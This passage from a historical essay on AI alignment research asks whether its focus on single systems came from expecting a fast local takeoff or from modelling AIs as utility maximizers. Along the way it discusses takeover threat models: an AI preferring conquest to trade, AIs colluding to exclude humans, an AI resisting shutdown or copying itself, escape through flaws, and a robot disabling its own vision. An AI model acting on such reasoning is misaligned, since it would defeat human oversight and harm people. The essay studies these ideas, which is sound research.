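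They then gave practical criteria for choosing problems. Each had to be work that researchers could start immediately and that few others were already doing. It also had to help people build aligned systems in particular, and be unsafe to hand over to an AI. For instance, an AI with reasons to manipulate its programmers shouldn't be used to work out how to stop AIs from manipulating people.

Soares and Fallenstein mentioned an intelligence explosion in support of two of these criteria. They wanted work specific to alignment partly because people might learn enough to set off an explosion before they understood how to build an aligned system. They also mentioned it because AIs might do much of the later research themselves, which made it important to know what humans had to do first. The revised paper, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, kept the same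 research topics but dropped the explosion from the point about alignment and moved the other mention to a footnote. They also wrote that the work should help whether smarter-than-human AI arrived in ten years or in a hundred. Because that claim is only about when AI arrives, it doesn't show that they were neutral about how fast it would improve afterwards.

Ideas about self-improvement still influenced the list. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) names six supporting papers, including one on reliable reasoning for self-improving agents. Such an agent has to decide whether to trust a successor that is more intelligent than itself and whose decisions it can't predict in detail. The problem doesn't require fast improvement, but it is a natural one to choose if you imagine an AI rewriting itself.

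The agenda also covers interaction between AIs, though from one agent's point of view. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an agent that plays a game against an exact copy of itself. In the earlier fishing example, an agent reasoning in the ordinary way treats its rival's choice as fixed and fishes heavily. But a copy always makes the same choice, so either both fish lightly and earn 6 or both fish heavily and earn 3, and the agent should fish lightly. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that this is also a question for game theory, but they want a procedure by which any one agent could find its best action.

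*MIRI's Approach*, a July 2015 post by Soares, explained that MIRI picked problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Soares imagined a Jupiter-sized computer whose only goal was to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to program it even with that much computing power, partly because nobody knew how to make it identify diamond in its own model of the world as that model changed.

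This method favours single systems whatever one believes about takeoff, because anyone who simplifies the problem of making AI go well will probably remove rival companies, governments and other AIs early on. Soares's example contains none of them. He did say that AI was "also a global coordination problem", because people have short-term incentives to cut corners. He called this important but said MIRI didn't focus on it. MIRI also didn't make strong claims about how quickly AI would become superintelligent.

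MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) sets out the premises behind its mission. In it, Soares considers the objection that machines would have to cooperate with people because the economy is too competitive for any AI to beat humanity as a whole. He agrees that an AI might cooperate at first, but asks what would happen if it gained a strong technological or strategic advantage. His argument depends on one system getting far ahead of the rest of the world, although it could do so slowly.

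Yudkowsky was using a similarly broad premise by March 2016, when the economist Bryan Caplan replied to his list of reasons for concern. Yudkowsky first claimed that an intelligent AI could have almost any goal and that most goals could lead it to harm people. His next premise was that AIs might gain ability very rapidly, become far more capable than humans, or both. His argument therefore no longer required rapid gains if AIs eventually became far more capable than humans.

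MIRI's fundraising post of December 2017 again centered on the leading project. MIRI hoped that developers could use a limited, aligned AI to end what it called the "acute risk period", during which new technology could still cause a global catastrophe. That plan requires that one project can do something decisive, even if that project never governs the world.

### The reasons side by side

| Document | Main reasons for attending to one system | Key words or claim |
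|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, note on singletons (2005) | Benefits of a singleton, with no advice about AI research | It could solve "certain fundamental coordination problems" |
| Yudkowsky, book chapter (drafted 2006) | Local takeoff, safety in the worst case, and ease of local action | "The first AI must be Friendly" |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) | Fast takeoff and goal-directed agents | Humans couldn't negotiate with much more capable machines |
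| MIRI, strategy conversation (2013) | Neglect by others, recruitment and academic attention | Technical work is needed "since no one else will" do it |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Fast takeoff leading to a decisive advantage, and goal-directed agents | The future "would depend on the superintelligence's motivations" |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) | Leverage | A slow takeoff would attract far more safety work later |
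| Soares and Fallenstein, research agenda (2014) | Goal-directed agents, and problems that are neglected and ready to work on | "nearly all goals can be better met with more resources" |
| MIRI, post on its approach (2015) | Specialization, and problems that stay hard when simplified | AI is "also a global coordination problem" |

Takeoff matters most in the writings that forecast the future and least in the research agenda. Perhaps the technical problems never depended on it. But MIRI also wanted academics to take the agenda seriously, as Muehlhauser had said in 2013, and computer scientists were more likely to accept an argument about incentives than one about an intelligence explosion. MIRI's researchers may therefore have left out a belief about takeoff that still guided them.

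### How far to trust these reasons

The MIRI and FHI documents came from a small circle of people who influenced each other, so their agreement is mostly evidence about that circle. Salamon wrote with Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Muehlhauser. Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher who knew both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, wrote in a review of *Superintelligence* that nearly all of its core ideas had appeared earlier or at the same time in Yudkowsky's work. He also complained that the two men treated the dangers of reward-maximizing AI as dangers of AI in general. That complaint fits the view that the focus on single systems came from assumptions about maximizers at least as well as the view that it came from expecting a fast local takeoff.

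Many of these writers were also defending a choice they had already made. Yudkowsky had been working on Friendly AI for years when he drafted his chapter, and MIRI's posts from the summer of 2015 were part of a fundraising campaign. People in that position have good reason to present every argument for their work, including ones that played no part in their decision. The 2013 conversation is better evidence because Muehlhauser described a recent change of mind and separated his reasons from Yudkowsky's. It also shows that an organization can adopt a single policy for several reasons.

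The most useful statements are those in which an author said what would change his plans. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that without sharp jumps he would expect to switch from making the first AI Friendly to making most AIs Friendly. He had little to gain by adding this, and it shows which part of his strategy depended on a fast local takeoff. Soares and Fallenstein gave no similar condition for dropping the study of single agents, so their agenda is much weaker evidence about what caused that focus.

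## Whether either belief was derived from the other

The takeoff and maximizer diagnoses are rivals only if the two beliefs are separate. If expecting a fast local takeoff committed people to the utility-maximizer model, or the other way round, both diagnoses would describe the same cause. Yudkowsky held both beliefs for years, so his example alone can't show whether one was derived from the other. It helps to look at which idea came first and which premises are needed to get from one to the other.

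### The intelligence explosion before utility functions

The mathematician I. J. Good already described an intelligence explosion in a 1959 lecture at IBM, in a passage that Stafforini reproduces on his website. Good argued that once people have designed a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one. He thought the result might be utopia or human extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

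In his better-known version, from 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes his conclusion that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

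Good clearly cared about the machines' goals, but his argument for the explosion doesn't include a utility function or a claim that the explosion would stay inside one project. He wrote of "the first ultraintelligent machine", which suggests a single machine at the start, but several firms could build the better machines that follow.

Yudkowsky's early argument was mainly about speed. He first wrote *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996, and he still opened the 2001 version (1.2.5) by asking what happens if computing speed doubles every two years and AIs then take over the research. If each doubling still takes two years of the researchers' thinking time, the first takes two calendar years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so the infinite series fits into four years. The argument would apply equally well to an entire industry whose firms bought each other's chips, and it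 makes no assumption about the AIs' goals.

Yudkowsky first described what AIs would want in terms of goals. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) discusses goal systems, subgoals and injunctions. In 2002 he argued with Ben Goertzel in a mailing list thread titled *Re: supergoal stability*. Goertzel doubted that anyone could predict from first principles whether such a complex system would be stable. By 2004 Yudkowsky was also writing about utility functions, warning, for instance, that an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a utility function that something quite different would satisfy.

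So he probably didn't derive the explosion from utility theory. But the dates are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a system that chooses subgoals by how well they serve a top-level goal is already fairly close to a maximizer. He may have had much the same agent in mind before he adopted the economists' term for it.

The maximizer model didn't come from the idea of an intelligence explosion either, since economists had it in the 1940s. AI researchers still lacked a reason to expect it to describe machines that nobody had designed as maximizers.

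### From self-improvement to utility

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist on the Singularity Institute's advisory board, supplied such a reason in September 2007. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, starts from Good's explosion and asks what a self-improving AI would be like. His answer goes as follows:

1. An intelligent system acts to achieve some goal, and acting uses up space, time, matter and energy, whatever the goal is.
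2. Some patterns of choice waste these resources. A driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles. A gambler with inconsistent beliefs will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.
3. By an extension of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a system with no such weaknesses must behave like a utility maximizer.
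4. A system that can redesign itself has a reason to remove its weaknesses, including ones that have never yet cost it anything.
5. Self-improving systems therefore come to behave like utility maximizers, whether they began as neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

Omohundro illustrated the role of foresight with a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper every day for a month. Evolution would remove this habit only if birds encountered shiny bumpers often enough for the attackers to leave fewer offspring. An AI that could inspect its own design might correct a similar fault before encountering a situation that triggered it.

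Omohundro also changed the theorem's basis. Von Neumann and his successors began with axioms that a rational agent ought to accept, but an AI with a complicated history might not obey them. Omohundro argued instead that disobeying them leaves an agent worse off.

These steps don't require the improvement to be fast or to happen in only one place. A thousand AIs could each spend thirty years removing their own inconsistencies. Omohundro (2009) explains in *AGI-08 Talk* that adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money. A world full of rival AIs might therefore produce utility maximizers more reliably than a world with only one AI.

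Omohundro himself expected AIs to live among others. In the 2007 talk he said they would have reason to build institutions that protect property, and he described a defence for weak systems called "energy encryption". A weak system scrambles its stored energy so that only it can unscramble it, and throws away the key if a stronger system conquers it. If the stored energy is 100 units and conquest uses 20, the attacker would gain 80 without encryption but lose 20 with it, so even a small gain from trade is better. In early 2009 his website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), described his more recent work as a theoretical basis for "stable peaceful societies and ecosystems".

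### How much of the argument survives

Omohundro said that an AI would remove its irrationalities only if this didn't take too many resources. This exception is larger than it sounds, because an AI with limited computing power might keep many small inconsistencies. Suppose an inconsistency has a 1 percent chance of making an AI lose 1,000 units of utility, for an expected loss of 10. If finding and correcting it would use computing worth 20 units, a sensible AI would leave it alone.

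An agent can also avoid exploitation without having a utility function over everything, and one way is to remember its past choices. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* describes a rule against any action that would combine with earlier ones to produce a guaranteed loss. A driver following it might pay to go from Palo Alto to San Francisco and then to Berkeley, but would refuse to pay to return to Palo Alto, because they would be back where they started with less money. Their preferences are still circular, so no utility function fits them, but nobody can keep taking their money.

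The same post contrasts Omohundro's favourite example with real chess programs. Omohundro said that a chess robot, unless people designed it very carefully, would resist being turned off and try to copy itself to other machines. Today's programs are far better than any human at chess, yet they choose only among legal moves. This shows that an AI can be extremely capable while choosing from a narrow range of actions. Omohundro's argument was about systems that can plan changes to themselves, which these programs don't do, so they don't refute it.

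The philosopher Adam Bales examines the argument from exploitation more formally in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and concludes that it fails to show that advanced AI must act as if it maximizes expected utility. Self-improvement and competition still give an AI some reason to become more consistent, but how far it goes depends on the drawbacks of doing so and on its original goals.

### From utility back to takeoff

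Omohundro thought the inference also worked in the opposite direction, because any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself. A better algorithm helps with everything the system does afterwards. Suppose an AI makes 100 paperclips a day and will run for 1,000 days. If it spends the first 50 days on a redesign that doubles its output, it makes 190,000 paperclips instead of 100,000. It forgoes 5,000 paperclips during those 50 days, so a redesign that long increases the total only if it raises output by more than about 5.3 percent.

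Being a maximizer therefore gives an AI a reason to look for improvements, but doesn't ensure that there are any to find. Whether improvement turns into an explosion depends on how much each gain helps with the next, which is a fact about AI research rather than the AI's goals. Two AIs with the same utility function could have very different prospects for improvement if one were the first of its kind and the other had already used up the easy gains.

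Concluding that a takeoff would be local requires a further step, since AIs may trade their improvements instead of hiding them. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* is a useful check because it assumes utility-maximizing agents throughout and still leaves open whether one or several end up with power.

Hoffman lists several things that could stop a stronger AI from conquering its rivals. Other agents can jointly punish aggressors, and a potential victim can make its hardware or algorithms useless to a conqueror. A weak AI that specializes in conflict might also beat a stronger one that has neglected its defences. Research can also have diminishing returns. If further research won't pay for itself until the economy grows, the leading project has no reason to continue, while its rivals still have a reason to catch up. If research instead had increasing returns and kept paying better than any other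 investment, the leader could gain an insurmountable advantage.

A local takeoff is also conceivable without any utility maximizers. In *Total Nano Domination*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a race to run human minds on very fast computers. One team succeeds a day before its rivals, and its emulated researchers think 10,000 times as fast as people. That day gives them about 27 years of thinking time, and more once they start making themselves faster. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, but it shows that one team could pull far ahead without any utility maximizers. The researchers are copies of human beings, with the usual human inconsistencies, and their lead grows because they work fast and control the whole research process.

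In a list of his positions that December, Yudkowsky wrote that the default takeoff begins with an AI that improves itself haphazardly, so its values may drift. Those values become fixed only once the AI is intelligent enough to guarantee the results of changing itself. The AI doesn't need a fixed utility function to begin its takeoff but has one by the end, which is the same order as in Omohundro's argument.

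### Ten units from trade, a thousand from conquest

The two beliefs meet most clearly in an exchange from late November 2008. In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson warned that people can turn any new technology into a total war just by expecting others to treat it as one. Yudkowsky answered with the choice that would face an AI with a decisive lead and no concern for people:

| Option | Payoff to the AI |
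|---|---|
| Share technology and trade | 10 units of utility |
| Take over the universe | 1,000 units of utility |

Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson agreed that such an AI would take over. Hanson said that if "unfriendly" meant an AI that saw itself in a total war, it would of course fight, but that Yudkowsky hadn't defined the word.

A fast local takeoff adds the table's second row, the option to take over the universe. An AI no stronger than its rivals doesn't have that option, however much it would gain from it. Under the maximizer model, the AI picks the option with the larger number. Yudkowsky drew nearly this distinction the next day, in *Singletons Rule OK*. He wrote that the technology creates the option of becoming a singleton, but that this alone doesn't determine what an agent with that option will do. An AI that only wants paperclips would take everything unless an earlier treaty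 bound it, but other possible agents would leave people alone.

Changing one belief at a time shows how much each contributes. Without a fast local takeoff, a hundred equally strong maximizers might each hold 10 of the 1,000 units. A war that destroys 40 percent of the total would then be a bad bet for all of them, as it was for the two evenly matched AIs described earlier. Each would have a 1 percent chance of winning the remaining 600 units, so fighting would be worth 6 units on average, less than the 10 it already has.

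This peace could be fragile, however. If a war would leave 600 units, an AI gains by starting one when its chance of winning is above 10/600, or about 1.7 percent, which is less than twice the chance of an average member of the group. A maximizer with an unlimited goal will risk everything at odds most people would refuse, so it needs a much smaller lead than a cautious agent would to find conquest attractive. The other ninety-nine could reduce its chances by agreeing to unite against any attacker. Whether a given lead is enough thus depends partly on the AI's goals and partly on what the others do, and having the option of conquest isn't fully separate from choosing it.

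A single AI could still be dominant but have a limited goal. If it can't get more than 10 units of utility from anything, taking over the universe is worth no more to it than trade, and it will prefer trade if takeover involves any extra effort. But like the delivery robot with its off-switch, it may still have reason to prevent interference. If takeover raises its chance of reaching its 10 units from 95 to 99 percent, it will take over unless the drawbacks outweigh the expected gain of 0.4 units. The danger is smaller if the AI considers only a narrow set of actions, like the chess program, or cares about the people it would be taking over.

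| | Unlimited goals | Limited goals |
|---|---|---|
| **One AI far ahead** | Conquest is worth far more than trade | The AI may be content to trade, unless people threaten its goal |
| **Many AIs, evenly matched** | War among the AIs usually costs more than it gains, but they may join forces against people | The AIs have little reason to fight over resources |

Yudkowsky also worried about the lower left of this table. He wrote that even if many unfriendly AIs advanced at the same pace and traded with each other, they might reach a compromise among themselves and "eat the biosphere". His forecast of disaster for humanity didn't depend on a local takeoff, although his forecast of a single winner did.

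### Are AIs *Homo economicus*?

Hanson addressed self-interest directly in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* on 9 December. Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson's models treated AIs as black boxes much like humans. Hanson found this odd, because people usually complain that economists' models aren't human enough. By default, economists assume that everyone is selfish, immortal and fully informed, never makes a mistake, and keeps every bargain. To a first approximation, he wrote, they can't usually tell whether the agents in their models are people or AIs.

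He listed some ways to make the models fit AIs better, such as accounting for their ability to copy themselves, keep backups and run at different speeds. AIs might also buy and sell parts of their minds, or let others inspect their thoughts to prove they meant to keep a promise. He did not expect these abilities to make cooperation collapse. He thought genuinely selfish creatures would have to spend somewhat more on policing, but not vastly more, and that a global economy could survive.

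Yudkowsky mainly objected that Hanson had left out AIs' ability to expand their own brains and redesign their own software, which Yudkowsky thought would bring much larger gains than running faster or becoming more numerous. He otherwise agreed, writing that AIs are "more like economic agents than humans are". Hanson replied that his models already covered improvements such as better mind parts that AIs could buy or sell. Their debate had been about how easy these improvements were to make and how much they would add.

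Two people both thought AIs would resemble the rational agents of economics, but they had come to different conclusions about how AI improves. One expected a large population of AIs to go on trading under law, and the other expected one AI to outgrow the rest. This is strong evidence that utility theory doesn't by itself lead people to picture a single system.

The exchange also shows what Yudkowsky feared if he was wrong about locality. Hanson had argued two days earlier that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would endanger those institutions. Yudkowsky answered that AIs could watch all their investments at once and inspect the source code of their advisers, so they would have no trouble agreeing to cut humans out of the legal system while keeping it for themselves. Hanson thought it would be far from easy to exclude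 humans without damaging the system.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson could prove this point from self-interest alone. Human societies have often denied some people legal rights while keeping working courts for everyone else, which supports Yudkowsky. But an AI that helps expropriate the slowest members of society has some reason to wonder whether it will later be among the slowest, which supports Hanson.

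Yudkowsky has since returned to the limits of trade, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He gives an example in which Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns more quickly than Sylvania. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make what it wants and Sylvania needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively better at and they trade, they need 25 and 45. Trade therefore saves the stronger country only one hour. If seizing Sylvania's land would save Freedonia more than that, after subtracting the labour of seizing it, Freedonia would have the same self-interested reason to seize the land. Whether it could save that much depends on how unequal the two countries are, so the argument again depends on takeoff.

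### How the two beliefs support each other

Yudkowsky's single-AI scenario requires an AI that could take over and would choose to. If a researcher sees a 50 percent chance that some AI gets far enough ahead, and an 80 percent chance that such an AI would use its lead to take control, the chance of the whole scenario is 40 percent. Halving either number cuts it to 20 percent. If someone holds both beliefs, it is hard to say which is responsible for the worry, because giving up either one would weaken the worry equally.

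The two numbers aren't entirely independent either. Omohundro's argument applies best to an AI that gets ahead by rewriting itself. Perhaps only half of all advanced AIs would behave like ambitious maximizers, but 80 percent of those that had overtaken everyone else this way would. A researcher who stops expecting runaway self-improvement therefore loses part of the case for maximizers too, but not all of it, since competition between AIs would still reward consistency.

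Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* discusses AI preferences separately from growth and devotes a section to whether an explosion would be local or distributed. He is therefore unlikely to have simply confused these questions, at least by then.

Both beliefs may still come from the same style of thinking. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that he thought Yudkowsky was wrong about recursive self-improvement and consequentialism "in a related way". (Consequentialism here means choosing actions by their expected results, as a utility maximizer does.) Ngo thought that Yudkowsky's early writing on self-improvement had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction. An idealized optimizer and an idealized loop of self-improvement both leave out many of the constraints on real systems, such as computing costs, slow experiments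 and dependence on suppliers. Someone who finds such idealizations convincing might well accept both without inferring either from the other.

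## Researchers who expected slow takeoff and still studied single systems

People who doubted a fast local takeoff are a better test than Yudkowsky of whether that forecast caused the focus on single systems, because he believed in both foom and maximizers. If the doubters worked on single systems anyway, the forecast wasn't necessary for their focus.

When MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, two users of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the field's early discussion, debated how strongly Friendly AI research depended on a "hard" (very fast) takeoff. Both thought the research mattered either way, and one pointed out that an AI could become strong enough to threaten humans by growing gradually. But the same user complained of regularly seeing claims that motivating the research required arguing for a hard takeoff, so some people evidently did think it depended on one.

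### Christiano's forecasts

Paul Christiano is the best test case because he wrote down his expectations about takeoff while he was working on alignment. His earliest estimate seems to be in the discussion of *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, a post by Wei Dai that was online by August 2013. Dai was considering an AI that would take charge of the universe, and thought its designers would need to solve most of the open problems in philosophy. A commenter replied that he hadn't seen strong arguments for designing such a singleton with present knowledge. The best reason he knew was the possibility of a fast takeoff, which he put at "say < 10% probability".

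The commenter was almost certainly Christiano, because he refers to "indirect normativity" as his own proposal and Dai's post credits a version of it to Christiano. Indirect normativity is a way of defining an AI's goals by what people would want after reflection. The comment is probably from 2013 or soon after.

Dai asked whether "fast" meant that AI would arrive soon or that it would improve quickly once it arrived. The commenter meant the second. He typically imagined a transition of at least several years, which he called "still very fast", with time to experiment along the way. His 10 percent figure was therefore about how long the transition would take, and not directly about whether one project would outgrow the rest.

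In his August 2014 essay *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, Christiano expected economic growth to become at least ten times as fast, wages to fall very far, and human values to stop being the only goals that shape the future. He didn't expect any of this to come in "discrete jumps". He imagined 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and companies such as PepsiCo running themselves in pursuit of goals that no human cares about. This describes a distributed takeoff, though he didn't call it one. He noted that the first two predictions are prominent in Hanson's work and that he got many of his points from Carl Shulman.

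Christiano never ruled out a fast takeoff. He later gave about a 30 percent chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a similar figure, about a third, and describes him as Hanson's successor as the leading gradualist. His estimate doesn't necessarily mean he became more worried about speed, because a three-year transition could be slow by the standard in his early comment and still count as fast under the economic test.

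### One AI and one operator

In November 2016 Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built by scaling up known methods, without new insight into how intelligence works. He imagined someone using reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, to create an automated organization that maximizes its profit. The law can restrain such organizations while they are weak, and their shareholders can collect the profits. But he wrote that once the organizations become much more powerful than their owners and the police, nobody has a ready way to make them represent the shareholders' interests.

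This is similar to the world in the Production Web, Critch's 2021 story about automated companies. Christiano also described how competition could undermine an agreement to use only deliberately limited AIs. Anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few defectors might overtake the majority who kept to it. He thought this would be especially risky if AI progress was surprisingly rapid, but also if politics was tense or many separate groups were developing AI. Yet he recommended working on how to train one system to pursue what its users want.

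He gave several reasons, none of which requires a local takeoff. Researchers could begin immediately, because the methods that might produce prosaic AGI already existed. Not knowing the details of the eventual system was only a limited drawback. If four designs were equally likely and each needed a completely different solution, a researcher who picked one would have a one-in-four chance of working on the right one, so knowing the design in advance would make the work at most four times as efficient.

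Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as it would be if AI came later, when more people would have worked on the problem. If there is a 10 percent chance that it arrives that soon, the early case counts for 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the later one for 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so more than half the expected value of the work comes from the less likely case. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had used the same kind of reasoning to recommend preparing for fast takeoffs, but Christiano applied it to when AI arrives.

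Some MIRI researchers thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible. Christiano answered that if they were right, knowing it would be very valuable, because people would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. So he presented single-system research partly as a way to find out how much coordination the world needs.

Christiano gave his best-known definition of alignment in April 2018. When he calls an AI *A* aligned with an operator *H*, he means that *A* "is trying to do what H wants it to do". An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes *H* prefers them to oranges is still aligned. An aligned AI could also make far worse mistakes, including building an unaligned successor by accident. Christiano wanted to separate an AI's motives from its knowledge and ability because he thought the motives were the more urgent problem and would need different techniques.

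The definition covers only one AI and its operator. Dai objected that it left out problems he considered just as urgent, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by other AIs. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities implicitly, and said he wanted to be able to discuss the problems separately. But Dai had a point about the effect, because once "alignment" means the relation between one AI and its operator, people who set out to work on alignment will tend to leave other AIs for later.

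Doubting a fast takeoff changed which single system Christiano wanted to design. Dai's Friendly AI would govern the world, but the commenter thought people might not need one if owners could keep control of their AIs. Dai considered that a terrible idea because he didn't trust the owners with so much power. Expecting gradual progress also changed what Christiano thought a solution would need. In another thread under Dai's post, someone who was probably also Christiano argued that if a new AI could exploit a flaw to escape control, the slightly weaker AI before it could probably help people spot the flaw. He added that if the new AI did escape, it wouldn't be much smarter than the other AIs already at work. Neither protection would exist if one AI had leapt far ahead of the others. Christiano's forecast made aligning a single system look easier, but it didn't persuade him to work on something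 else.

### The cleaning robot

Christiano and other machine learning researchers set out a research agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them could lead to needlessly speculative arguments. They based the case for their research on systems that were becoming more autonomous, working in more complex surroundings, and increasingly being trained by reinforcement learning.

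"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office cleaning robot as its main example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, or switch off its own vision so that it can't see any mess. It might stick a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting, or bring habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous. Its owners can't check every decision it makes, such as whether a stray item is a sweet wrapper or somebody's phone.

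The vase problem shows how this kind of research involves other people and machines. Penalizing the robot for how far the office is from its starting state would make it resist changes that anyone else made, so it might carry back a chair that a colleague had just moved. A better method compares the result of the robot's plan with what would have happened if it had stood still. Even that can fail, because a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely just stop.

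Amodei and colleagues also suggest giving the robot an impact budget. That would help with one robot, but a budget for each robot doesn't set a limit for the fleet as a whole. If each robot may use 1 percent of a building's water, 200 robots are together allowed twice the available supply.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists some "multi-agent approaches" to side effects, based on the idea that an AI should avoid harming the interests of everyone around it. Its leading example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 method in which an AI and a human work together to achieve the human's goals. This involves two agents, but in Critch and Krueger's terms it is still single/single delegation, with one person and one AI.

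MIRI produced its own machine learning agenda in the same year. Taylor (2016) covers eight research areas, some about specifying what an AI should value and others about limiting the damage from its designers' mistakes. MIRI required solutions to work for systems much more capable than today's, and ruled out any that depend on an AI failing to think of a particular strategy. Both requirements concern how capable the AI is, so they would still apply if it reached that level after thirty years of smooth progress.

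### Two more cases

Rohin Shah defended Christiano's definition in 2018 because it isolated the major, urgent difficulty in one subproblem. An AI that tried to do what people want could still make mistakes, but he thought these were much less likely to cause human extinction. He didn't tie this argument to a view of takeoff. One reader called his comment the best concise argument for building something that doesn't look like an expected-utility maximizer. Shah could recommend moving away from the maximizer model and still study one AI at a time, so his case bears more on the maximizer diagnosis. Christiano also warned against assuming that an AI wants whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people aren't trying to maximize it.

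Brian Tomasik's forecast is clearer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014, revised until 2019), he expects a "soft takeoff" in which many parts of society adapt together to small advances, though he doesn't rule out a single project that "goes foom". He still examines what a rogue AI would do if it gained control of the Earth, such as colonizing the galaxy. He was asking how much suffering the future might contain, and even an unlikely scenario can matter a great deal to that question if it would affect the whole galaxy.

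### People who chose other problems

Hanson and Drexler fit the takeoff diagnosis more closely. Well before his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson built economic models in which machines replace some workers and make others more productive. He later asked how growth, wages and law would change in an economy full of AIs. Drexler, who expected AI services to improve one another without any one agent taking off, wrote about how to organize many systems with limited tasks.

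One participant in a discussion in about 2019 rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff and was also less interested in single-system research. They thought a continuous takeoff would give people warning of each danger, because weaker systems would cause smaller disasters first. They expected competition and the gradual drift of human values to do more damage in the long run than technical errors in AI. They also doubted that specific technical work could help much before anyone knew how powerful AI would be built, unless powerful AI was coming very soon.

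Critch's stories of catastrophe cover both fast and slow takeoffs, so someone who shares his concern could expect very rapid progress and still have good reason to study groups of AI systems.

In his 2025 *Foom & Doom* posts, Byrnes forecasts a sudden local takeoff and works on aligning a single system, which fits the diagnosis. But he considers alignment a top priority under slow takeoff too, so he might well have chosen the same problem even if he had expected one.

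| Researcher | View of takeoff | Picture of AI | Chosen problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Probably gradual, with many AIs, but a substantial chance of a fast one | A trained system whose motives may differ from what its training rewarded | Getting one AI to try to do what its operator wants |
| Amodei and colleagues | None needed; they set superintelligence aside | A learning system that may have the wrong objective | Accidents caused by one system |
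| Shah | None stated in his 2018 comments | Preferably not a utility maximizer | The same as Christiano's |
| Tomasik, for the Center on Long-Term Risk | Soft, with a local takeoff possible | A rogue AI with its own goals | What one dominant AI would do, and how much suffering would follow |
| Hanson | Distributed | Many economic agents | Growth, wages and law in an economy of AIs |
| Drexler | Possibly very fast, but spread over many services | Services with limited tasks | Organizing many systems safely |
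| Critch | Danger at either speed | AIs and automated firms in competition | Relations among many people and many AIs |
| Byrnes | Sudden and local | A new kind of AI, unlike today's language models | Aligning that AI before it arrives |

Christiano studied single systems without expecting a fast local takeoff, which refutes the claim that nobody would. His case is weaker evidence against the claim that people studied single systems because they took the possibility of such a takeoff seriously. He gave it a probability of up to 10 percent at first and about 30 percent later, and by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's reasoning, even the lower figure could justify preparing for it. He told Critch that the possibility of fast progress was a reason to start early, but his main arguments from 2016 would hold even if the probability of a fast local takeoff were zero.

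The table can't show how common any of these combinations was, because it leaves out most of the field and includes some people for contrast. The people in the table also differ in training, which could explain their choice of problem about as well as their views on takeoff could. Hanson is an economist, and economists are used to studying many agents at once. Christiano and most of the 2016 group worked on algorithms, where the usual task is to make one program do what it should.

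### Whether later researchers inherited the problem

Christiano may have learned the problem from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. If he did, and they chose it because they expected a local takeoff, their expectation helped cause his focus on single systems even though he didn't share it.

There is some evidence that Paul Christiano was working on MIRI's problems at about the time he was doubting its forecast of a fast takeoff. At MIRI's strategy meeting in October 2013, Holden Karnofsky asked what "Paul", evidently Christiano, was doing. According to the transcript, Muehlhauser answered that Paul was developing a result in mathematical logic from a workshop in November 2012.

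His vocabulary has the same origin. Christiano first called his subject "the AI control problem", following Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He switched to "alignment" in 2017 after an email discussion with several people at MIRI. One of them had suggested the word for what Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem, the problem of getting an AI to serve the people who build it. Christiano thought that essentially all of MIRI's work fitted his narrower definition. His 2014 essay had described a future much like Hanson's, but he took the problem he worked on largely from Hanson's opponents.

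Bostrom's book also reached people who decided what to fund. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* reports that the organization paused its investigation of the subject but kept up with major new material, including the book. This shows how ideas could spread, but not that they determined what anyone funded.

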